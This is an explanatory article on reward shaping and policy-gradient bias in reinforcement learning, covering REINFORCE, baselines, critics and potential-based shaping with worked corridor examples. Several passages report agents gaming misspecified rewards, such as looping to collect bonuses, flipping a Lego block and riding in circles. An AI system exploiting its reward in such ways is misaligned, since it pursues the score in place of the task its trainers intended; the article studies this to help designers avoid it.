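# Reward shaping and unbiased policy gradients: giving a learning agent dense advice without changing its objective

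## Sparse rewards, policy gradients and what "unbiased" means

Reward shaping is the practice of giving a reinforcement learning agent extra rewards during training so that it learns a task faster. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Most problems come with an obvious reward of their own, such as a win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem, to take the examples in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*. This is the task reward, and it defines what the agent is supposed to achieve. It often comes late and seldom. A shaping reward is whatever the trainer adds in the meantime, positive or negative, so that the agent trains on

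$$r' = r + F,$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $F$ the shaping reward.

Advice is broader and includes any outside signal about which states or actions are good, whether from a person, a program or another model. "Keep to the right" is advice, and it becomes a shaping reward when the trainer gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step to the right. But an agent trained on $r + F$ learns to collect $r + F$, while the trainer wants it to collect only $r$.

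The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* (Fernandez, 2020) traces its first use to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals" and defines it in the usual way, as reinforcing successive approximations to a target response. The procedure is older than the name. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) dates it to 1938 at the latest and gives the example of a rat that Skinner taught to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it. The size of the steps matters. One of Fernandez's sheep, which had always avoided people, mostly walked away when the trainer skipped ahead to feeding by hand. When the trainer went one step at a time, the sheep eventually accepted a brush in 29 of 30 trials.

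Roboticists borrowed the word "shaping" from Skinner in the 1990s, along with "reinforcement", as Shalizi notes in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of a 1998 book by Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti. Dorigo and Colombetti had already used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a chosen behaviour (Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), *Robot shaping*). The trainer in such work could be a computer program. *Incremental Robot Shaping* describes one that evaluates the robot's behaviour with a single number, which is much easier to produce than a correction for every step.

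Reinforcement learning borrowed the idea of shaping from Skinner but changed it. Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the early approximations as the animal improves, until only the finished behaviour brings food. In reinforcement learning, the shaping reward is usually added to the task reward throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting it.

### Why rare success teaches slowly

At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode,

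$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$ with three squares in a column and an exit at each end. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the lower exit and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0$, every move has zero value except the last one, from the square beside the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up from the middle square is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can always turn round later and still collect the full reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the move towards the goal is worth 1 from the nearest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the furthest, so delay reduces the return and the shortest path is best.

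Even an agent that moves at random soon finds the exit of a corridor this short. Most interesting tasks are longer, and their rewards are sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A batch of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no success, and a batch of 1,000 has about a 90% chance. Measuring the success rate to within a tenth of its value takes around a million attempts, and to improve, an agent must detect differences of about that size between one way of acting and another.

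If an agent never succeeds, no refinement of the policy gradient will help it learn. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make this point about language models trained on answers marked right or wrong. If neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, the model has nothing to learn from.

### The score-function estimator

The policy of a modern agent is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The expected return from the start of an episode is written $J(\theta)$. The policy gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that increases $J$ fastest. The agent cannot compute it directly because $J$ depends on how the environment responds to actions, which the agent does not know.

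Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to estimate the gradient from experience alone. The method, REINFORCE, rests on one identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. For a single decision in which action $a$ earns $R(a)$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\, \nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, \big[ R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \big].$$

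The right-hand side is an average over actions that the policy itself picks. So the agent can act, observe the reward, multiply it by $\nabla \log \pi(a)$, and repeat; the mean of these products approaches the true gradient. For an episode of many steps the same argument gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t \Big].$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, known in statistics as the score, is the change in parameters that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. It equals $\nabla \pi$ divided by $\pi$. The division compensates for sampling, because an action that the policy rarely tries gets a larger update each time it is tried. The return $G_t$ scales the update and sets its sign. It counts rewards only from step $t$ onwards, since an action cannot affect what came before it. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives later decisions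 less weight and disappears when $\gamma = 1$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes played with the current policy. The environment's probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of their logarithm is zero.

The formula also shows a second reason why learning from sparse rewards is slow. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, then $G_t$ is the same at every step, so every action in a winning episode gets the same credit, even the blunders. The useful actions stand out only over many episodes, because they occur more often in wins than in losses. Williams found this version of the algorithm "especially slow" and attributed this to its uniform spreading of credit and blame over all past steps.

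### Baselines

The estimator is noisy even when rewards are plentiful. For example, suppose a policy with one parameter $w$ chooses action A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and action B otherwise. The score is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. If A gives a reward of 101, B gives 100 and $p$ is one half, an update is $+50.5$ after A and $-50$ after B. The average, 0.25, is the correct gradient, but it is about two hundred times smaller than a typical update. Subtracting 100.5 from every reward makes both updates $+0.25$, which removes the noise without changing the average.

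The number subtracted is a baseline, and it may be any quantity $b(s)$ that depends on the state alone. Its contribution to the average update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[ b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \big] = b(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

$$= b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. We can factor $b(s)$ out of the sum only because it does not depend on the action, so a baseline that varies with the action generally requires a correcting term. Even if $b(s)$ is a poor guess, it does not change the average of the gradient estimate, though it can add noise.

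Williams proved this for any baseline independent of the action, and noted that the theory gives no reason to choose one such baseline over another. But in experiments, a baseline that tracked recent rewards could greatly speed up convergence and sometimes changed the outcome. In one set of simulations, the agent searched for the peak of a curve by drawing points from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width it could adjust. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre reached any peak.

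That failure shows the limits of "unbiased", which describes the average of one update, not where a long run of updates ends. Williams gives the example of a simple learner with two actions. On average, each update moves it towards the better action, but it still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one, because an unlucky run can leave it with a policy that no longer tries the better one.

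### Critics

Much of the remaining noise comes from the return itself, which includes the randomness of every later action and environment response. A critic is a learned estimate $V(s)$ of the expected return from state $s$. Pairing a learner with a critic was already a widely used approach to delayed rewards when Williams wrote.

A critic can serve as a baseline. The agent still plays the episode to its end, then subtracts $V(s_t)$ from the return it got. The difference estimates the action's advantage, which Murphy defines as the expected return after taking the action minus the expected return from following the policy. By the proof above, errors in $V$ do not change the average gradient estimate.

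The critic can also take the place of the return. The agent then waits for a single reward and uses

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

as its estimate of the advantage. Now only one step's worth of luck enters, and the noise falls sharply. There is a further gain where rewards are sparse: after a success the critic can raise its estimate for the states that led there, and later visits to those states give the agent a signal without another success. But the term $V(s_{t+1})$ depends on the action, through the state that the action led to, so its errors no longer cancel. If the critic overrates a dead end by 0.2, every action that leads into it earns $0.2\gamma$ too much credit, and averaging over more episodes does not remove the excess. Only a better critic does. Many algorithms compromise by summing several real rewards before they switch to the critic, which brings back some of the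 noise and reduces the bias.

### Three things called bias

The word "bias" covers three faults that are easy to run together:

- The updates follow the gradient of some objective other than the expected task return.
- The best policy under the training objective is no longer a best policy for the task.
- The objective is the intended one, but the average of the estimates differs from its gradient.

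The critic that overrates a dead end biases only the gradient estimate. The objective and its best policy are unchanged, but the agent's updates point in a slightly wrong direction.

An exact gradient can lead to the wrong policy. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. REINFORCE applied to $r + F$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $r + F$, but $r + F$ is not the objective the trainer wanted.

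The objective can also change while the best policy stays the same, as happens with some common methods for training language models. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht analysed this for answers that earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer to a question. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$ over all questions. GRPO maximises the average of something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, and fine-tuning on the correct samples alone maximises the average of something close to $\log p$. All three rise with $p$, but they weight the questions differently. Relative to plain REINFORCE, the logarithm multiplies a question's gradient by 100 when $p = 0.01$ and by 2 when $p = 0.5$, while GRPO's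 idealised form multiplies it by about 10 and 2. The best policy is the same under all three if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, but it may differ if the model must do worse on some questions to do better on others.

Whether such a change of objective is a fault is debatable. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to plain $p$, and they observe that the logarithmic version is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if each question has a single correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) meets that condition by counting only the final answer as the model's output and treating the reasoning before it as a hidden variable. Maximising $\log p$ is then the direct analogue of ordinary supervised training.

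Whether a gradient estimate is unbiased depends on the objective. If a trainer draws answers until a fixed number are correct and trains on those, the estimate is unbiased for $\log p$ but biased for $p$. For shaping, "unbiased" strictly means that the estimate's average equals the true policy gradient of the task reward. Policy invariance is a different guarantee, that the best policies are the same with and without the shaping reward. The best-known way to guarantee this is potential-based shaping, which builds $F$ from differences between numbers assigned to states. Policy invariance concerns the policies that training would reach if it ran to perfection, and doesn't by itself determine how the agent behaves before then.

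## How extra rewards change what the agent learns

Suppose an agent trains on $r + F$. The return of each episode is then its task return plus the discounted sum of its shaping rewards, and the same is true of averages over episodes. Write $J$ for the expected task return, as before, and

$$J_F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t F_t\Big]$$

for the expected sum of the shaping rewards. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

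$$\nabla J_{r+F} = \nabla J + \nabla J_F.$$

REINFORCE applied to $r + F$ therefore estimates $\nabla J$ with a bias of exactly $\nabla J_F$, and averaging over more episodes does not reduce this bias.

How much this matters depends on $F$. If every policy collects the same expected amount of shaping reward, $\nabla J_F$ is zero and $F$ affects only the noise. If $F$ is a positive multiple of $r$, the two gradients point the same way. In general, a policy $\pi^*$ that is best for the task stays best under $r + F$ if and only if

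$$J_F(\pi) - J_F(\pi^*) \le J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

In words, no other policy may gain more in shaping reward than it loses in task return. Even when this condition holds, $\nabla J_F$ can oppose $\nabla J$ at policies the agent passes through during training, which slows learning.

When rewards are sparse, the second term matters most at the start of training. An agent that almost never succeeds has $\nabla J$ close to zero, so $F$ determines nearly the whole update. A good shaping reward can therefore help a lot, but with a bad one the agent may learn to maximize $F$ instead of doing the task.

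### A corridor with a profitable loop

A corridor has three squares: a start S, a middle M and a goal G. The discount is 0.9, and the task reward is 1 for reaching G, which ends the episode. Going straight from S to G takes two moves, so it is worth 0.9.

Now the trainer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each move from S to M. Going straight to G is worth $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$. But the agent can also step back to S and collect the bonus again. Shuttling between S and M for ever earns 0.5 on every second move, which is worth

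$$0.5\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.63.$$

The best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the goal, so its task return is zero. Even going back once before walking to G raises the agent's shaped return, to about 1.63.

For a general bonus $b$, shuttling beats going straight when

$$\frac{b}{0.19} > b + 0.9, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b > \frac{0.171}{0.81} \approx 0.21.$$

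The same number appears in the gradient. Suppose the agent always moves from S to M, and at M it goes on to G with probability $p$ and back to S otherwise. Its expected shaped return $V$ satisfies $V = b + 0.9\,[\,p + 0.9(1-p)V\,]$, so

$$V = \frac{0.9p + b}{0.19 + 0.81p}, \qquad \frac{dV}{dp} = \frac{0.171 - 0.81b}{(0.19 + 0.81p)^2}.$$

The task reward contributes the 0.171 and the bonus contributes the $-0.81b$, so the two terms always have opposite signs at M. A bonus of 0.1 leaves 53% of the true gradient. A bonus of 0.2 leaves 5%, so the agent still learns to go to G, but about twenty times more slowly at first. A bonus of 0.3 reverses the sign, so each update, on average, makes the agent less likely to finish.

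At S the bonus does what the trainer wanted. If the agent could also stand still there, the bonus would encourage it to move. The bonus causes harm at M, where the agent can go back and earn it again. A suitable penalty for going back would remove the gain from doing so.

### Why a smaller bonus only moves the threshold

A trainer who sees the agent shuttling might cut the bonus to 0.2. In this corridor that restores the best policy, but the safe size depends on the rest of the task. If G lies $n$ moves beyond M, going on from M is worth $\gamma^{n-1}$ and shuttling is worth $\gamma b/(1-\gamma^2)$. Looping therefore wins when

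$$b > \gamma^{\,n-2}\,(1 - \gamma^2).$$

With $n = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest safe bonus is the 0.21 found above. If the goal is 20 moves away instead, it falls to about 0.03. With $n = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 0.02, because later laps are discounted less. The largest safe bonus therefore shrinks as the goal gets farther away, and distant goals are the usual reason for adding a bonus.

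The threshold is also lower early in training. Suppose an agent that leaves M for the goal succeeds only one time in ten, because it has not yet learned the rest of the route. Leaving M is then worth a tenth as much, and any bonus above 0.021 makes the loop worth more than leaving. The agent may settle into the loop before it has practised enough to learn that the goal is worth more. A smaller bonus lowers this risk but also gives weaker guidance at S. The trainer can rarely calculate the threshold, because that requires knowing the values the agent is supposed to learn.

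### Bicycles, footballs and long episodes

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to both balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of the circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made the loop easy to maintain.

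A penalty for every move does not necessarily prevent the agent from going back and forth to collect extra rewards. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle example to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. If each move in the right direction earns an extra reward of 3, a step forward gives 2, while a step back still gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this without limit.

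Murphy's football-playing agent gets an extra reward for touching the ball. It can fall into a similar loop, because it can touch the ball any number of times, while a goal counts once. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

An agent can also exploit a reward without going in a loop. In an example from DeepMind (2020), an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

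Rewards that arrive at every step also affect the length of the episode. A constant reward $c$ per step adds $cT$ to the undiscounted return of an episode of $T$ steps. When all episodes have the same length, every policy gets the same addition and the gradient does not change. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, states the condition that all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length. Most tasks that end at a goal or a failure do not meet this condition. If $c$ is positive, the agent gains by delaying the end of the episode, even when the episode would end in success. If $c$ is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode sooner, and failing may be the fastest way to do that. For example, with a reward of $-1$ per step, $-5$ for failing and $10$ for reaching a goal 20 steps away, success returns $-10$, which is worse than the $-6$ from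 failing on the first step.

Knox describes a grid-world where an agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of $-1$ per step expresses that purpose exactly, because the return is then minus the time taken. A reward of 1 for each action towards the goal changes the task to taking as many such actions as possible. Reaching the goal ends these rewards, so the agent can collect more by repeatedly stepping away and back. The trainer could remove the incentive to loop by giving 0 for an action towards the goal and $-1$ for any other, but the reward would then contain the trainer's opinion of which moves are right. It would mislead the agent if that opinion were mistaken or somebody moved the goal.

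### Shaping in published work on driving

The mistake in these examples is obvious afterwards because they are so simple. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for the same mistake in published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 in detail, writing to the authors for information the papers left out.

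Knox and colleagues counted 13 of the 19 papers as using shaping and another 2 as arguably using it, though they acknowledge that this took some judgement because most of the papers never defined a separate task reward. The shaped behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping a distance from other vehicles and steering straight. These usually go with good driving but are sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the 8 papers with shaped reward functions in the detailed group explicitly separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed policy invariance. Two of the 8 acknowledged the shaping. Only one discussed its drawbacks, reporting that the car in a racing game kept to the centre of the track when a faster line was available.

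Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher in 7 of the 9 reward functions for which they could calculate both returns. In an example from Knox's slides, four steps of progress at $+1$ each and a crash at $-1$ add up to 3, while the parked car gets 0.

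They also calculated how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of staying parked. Even under the strictest of the 9 reward functions, driving would still have had the higher expected return if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the 9 came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

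These comparisons test the whole reward function, so they do not show that shaping alone caused the problem. A crash penalty that is too small would have the same effect without any shaping. When shaping rewards are mixed with rewards for what the trainer wants, it is hard to tell which kind is responsible. The distinction matters because trading off two things the trainer wants, such as fuel economy and safety, can be an improvement if the weights are right, while trading off safety against staying in the centre of the lane may only raise the score without improving the driving.

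One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an agent that is still learning to drive crashes constantly, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a reason to change the training, not the task reward. The trainer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

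They found no blatant loops like the bicycle's, and they suspect that trial and error had removed them. All 8 research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the agent behaved acceptably. This catches failures that show up during tuning, but it may miss a loop that another algorithm or a longer training run would find. Knox recommends writing down the task reward first, keeping any shaping reward separate, and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the agent is learning the wrong thing.

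### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write the shaping reward, but the rewards they write have some of the same flaws. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task, asked it for a reward function in Python, and trained an agent on that reward with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. The "one-shot" condition used the first working function. In the "revised" condition, they trained the agent for 500 episodes, reported the results and any suspected faults to the language model, and asked for a better function, up to three times. Nine of the thirteen tasks were small grid-worlds with sparse rewards. The table shows percentage success rates on four of these over the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

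| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In DoorKey the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It hardly ever succeeds without shaping, which helped enormously. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent often succeeded without shaping, every kind of shaping lowered the average success rate, though the handwritten reward lowered it only very slightly in LavaGap. We can't tell from a success rate after 3,000 episodes whether shaping changed the best policy or only slowed learning.

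One DoorKey function did produce the familiar loop. It gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, collecting a high shaped return and succeeding about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount of 0.99, so 0.02 on every second step of a very long episode adds up to about 1, the most these grid-worlds give for reaching the goal. They call this "reward flooding". The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Some functions also gave a bonus once per milestone. This stops the agent from collecting the bonus endlessly, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which trajectories score best.

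The quality of the function mattered far more than luck in training. Across five DoorKey functions, each trained with five random seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

It is less clear that the revisions caused the improvement. The revised condition also included a written list of common faults, which the one-shot condition lacked. When both conditions received the same full instructions, revision raised the average in five of six comparisons across three language models, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the improvement may come from telling the language model about reward flooding in advance.

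Automatic detection had problems too. The program raised an alarm when the average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, a rough version of Knox's comparison of the two returns. When Wang and colleagues switched the alarm off in a small test on KeyCorridor, with three runs per condition, success rose from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the alarm had been prompting needless revisions. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The alarm went off after every trial, and the language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been helping.

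## Shaping rewards that cancel out over an episode

The corridor bonus did harm because the agent could go back and earn it again at no cost. Ng, Harada and Russell found a general way to charge for going back. The trainer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to success. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the shaping reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

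This is potential-based shaping. The potential works like height on a map, and the agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for coming down. Klassen fixes the row of four positions this way, using potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting. A step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. Stepping forward and back therefore totals $-2$, as it did before any shaping, whereas the one-sided bonus had made it $+1$.

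The potential can be any function of the state. A poor choice can slow learning, but it does not change which policies are best.

### Why the total is the same for every policy

Consider an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Discounted back to the start, the first three shaping rewards are

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0),$$
$$\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1),$$
$$\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2).$$

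The positive term in each line reappears with a minus sign in the next, so the two cancel. Over the whole episode only the first and last potentials survive:

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_{T-1} = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $F_t$ is the shaping reward for the move from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happened in between. The same holds in a task that never ends, provided that the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^T$ then shrinks to zero.

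The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. $J_F$ is therefore a constant, and the bias $\nabla J_F$ is zero. The ranking of policies does not change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose shaped return is within 0.01 of the best possible is also within 0.01 of the best on the task itself.

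The same argument works from any point in an episode. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With shaping it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so comparisons between actions do not change.

This equation also suggests $V^*(s)$, the expected return from $s$ under the best policy, as a good potential. If $\Phi = V^*$, the best action in each state has an expected shaped reward of exactly zero, and every other action has a negative one. The agent could then act perfectly by looking one step ahead. Knowing $V^*$ exactly would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate can still help.

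Ng, Harada and Russell tested this in a grid-world where each move gave a reward of $-1$ and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. They estimated $V^*$ as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. Using this estimate as the potential sped up learning, and so did using half of it, even though that was far from the true values. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. They estimated the time $t$ for the whole route and set the potential to $-t\,(5 - n - 0.5)/5$ after $n$ flags, which treats the five legs as equally long and assumes that the agent is halfway along the current one.

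### The corridor repaired

In the corridor, give M a potential of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$ and leave S and G at zero. The move from S to M earns $0.9 \times 0.556 = 0.5$, the same bonus as before. But leaving M now costs 0.556, whichever way the agent goes. Going straight to the goal is worth

$$0.5 + 0.9\,(1 - 0.556) = 0.9,$$

as it was without any bonus. One lap from S to M and back is worth

$$0.5 + 0.9\,(-0.556) = 0,$$

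so shuttling for ever is worth 0 instead of 2.63.

The shaping reward penalizes the last move to G, even though the trainer wants the agent to make it. Penalizing only the move back would also stop this loop, but every route through M would then be worth 0.5 more than a route that avoids M. In a larger building, the agent might make a detour through M to collect the difference.

The size of the bonus no longer matters either. Let the bonus be $b$, so that $\Phi(M) = b/0.9$, and let the agent go on from M to G with probability $p$ as before. Its expected shaped return from S satisfies

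$$V = b + 0.9\Big[\,p\Big(1 - \frac{b}{0.9}\Big) + (1-p)\Big(0.9V - \frac{b}{0.9}\Big)\Big] = 0.9p + 0.81(1-p)V.$$

The bonus cancels, so the slope $dV/dp$ is $0.171/(0.19 + 0.81p)^2$, which is the true gradient of the task. The one-sided bonus had subtracted $0.81b$ from the numerator.

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The converse of the theorem also holds. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that adding $F$ preserves the best policies for every environment and every task reward if and only if $F$ is potential-based. For any other $F$, there is some environment and task reward for which no policy that is best under $r + F$ is best under $r$.

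The reason is easiest to see in tasks that end. If every route from a state $s$ to the end collects the same discounted total of shaping rewards, then $F$ is potential-based, with $\Phi(s)$ equal to minus that total. So if $F$ is not potential-based, some state has two routes to the end whose totals differ by an amount $\delta$. In an environment where those two routes are the only choices, and the one with less shaping reward earns $\delta/2$ more discounted task reward, the shaped agent takes the wrong route.

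The necessity result restricts only a trainer who must choose $F$ without knowing the environment. In the three-square corridor, a one-sided bonus of 0.1 leaves the best policy unchanged even though it is not potential-based. The same bonus changes the best policy when the goal is 20 moves away. Ng, Harada and Russell state this qualification in their abstract, where they claim necessity "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment.

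Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping methods, that the theorem does not require all useful shaping to be potential-based. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares potential-based shaping to a gradient in physics and uses the comparison to strengthen the conditions under which this shaping is the only additive change that always preserves the best policies.

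A trainer who does know the environment has more freedom. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised every change of reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. A new reward $r'$ has the same best actions as $r$ exactly when there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

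with equality for the actions that were best under $r$ and for no others. $\Psi(s)$ is then the best expected return from $s$ under the new reward. With a bonus of 0.1 in the corridor, $\Psi$ is 1 at both M and S, and going back from M is worth only 0.9, so the condition holds. With a bonus of 0.3, going straight from S is worth 1.2. Going back from M is then worth at least 1.08, more than the 1 for going on, and the condition fails.

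Skalse and colleagues also catalogued what other changes preserve, because someone who infers a reward from human behaviour cannot detect a change that leaves the behaviour the same. The weaker the property to preserve, the more changes are allowed:

| Change to the reward | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average | The value of every action under every policy |
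| Adding potential-based shaping | Differences between the values of actions in a state, and the ranking of policies |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | The ranking of policies |
| Any change that meets the condition above | The set of best policies |

The last row allows the most freedom in choosing a bonus but gives the least protection during training. The corridor bonus of 0.1 falls in this row, and it removed almost half of the gradient at M. Checking the condition also requires $\Psi$, and finding $\Psi$ is about as hard as solving the task.

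### Shaping as a first guess

Shaping rewards can help an agent learn even if they cancel by the end of an episode. For one common kind of learner, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that they have the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each move it shifts the entry part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Now take two such learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for state $s$. On their first update, the shaped learner's error is

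$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} 0 - 0,$$

and the other learner's error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

These are equal, so both entries change by the same amount. By induction, the changes stay equal as long as the two learners have the same experiences, so their tables continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state.

In the repaired corridor, the shaped learner gets a reward of 0.5 the first time it moves from S to M. The other learner gets no reward for this move, but it already values M at 0.556, and $0.9 \times 0.556$ is also 0.5. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate of the values, which the learner gradually revises with experience.

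The equivalence requires both learners to use a table and the same learning rate, and to choose actions by the differences between values in a state, not by their absolute size. The usual rules for choosing actions meet this last condition, including always taking the best-looking action and doing so except for occasional random moves. Wiewiora extends the result to related methods that learn from successive value estimates. Bahrpeyma points out that it does not carry over automatically to neural networks, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. An agent that learns from full returns instead uses the potential as a kind of baseline.

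Wiewiora concluded that when the agent stores its values in a table, the trainer can set the starting values instead of changing the reward. He also warned that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, starting values that are too high keep that time polynomial, because the agent tries something else whenever an action turns out worse than estimated. A potential that is too low in the unexplored part of a maze can therefore slow the agent greatly without changing the best policy.

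### Potentials that change during training

A trainer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t),$$

where $t$ is the time of arrival in $s$ and $t'$ the time of arrival in $s'$. The sum still telescopes, because the agent pays back on leaving a state exactly what it received for entering.

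Suppose that M has a potential of 0.8 when the agent arrives and the trainer cuts it to 0.5 before the agent leaves. The shaping reward must still subtract 0.8 when the agent leaves. If it subtracted only 0.5, the agent would keep the extra 0.3, and if the potential kept rising and falling at the right moments, the agent could again gain reward by going around a loop.

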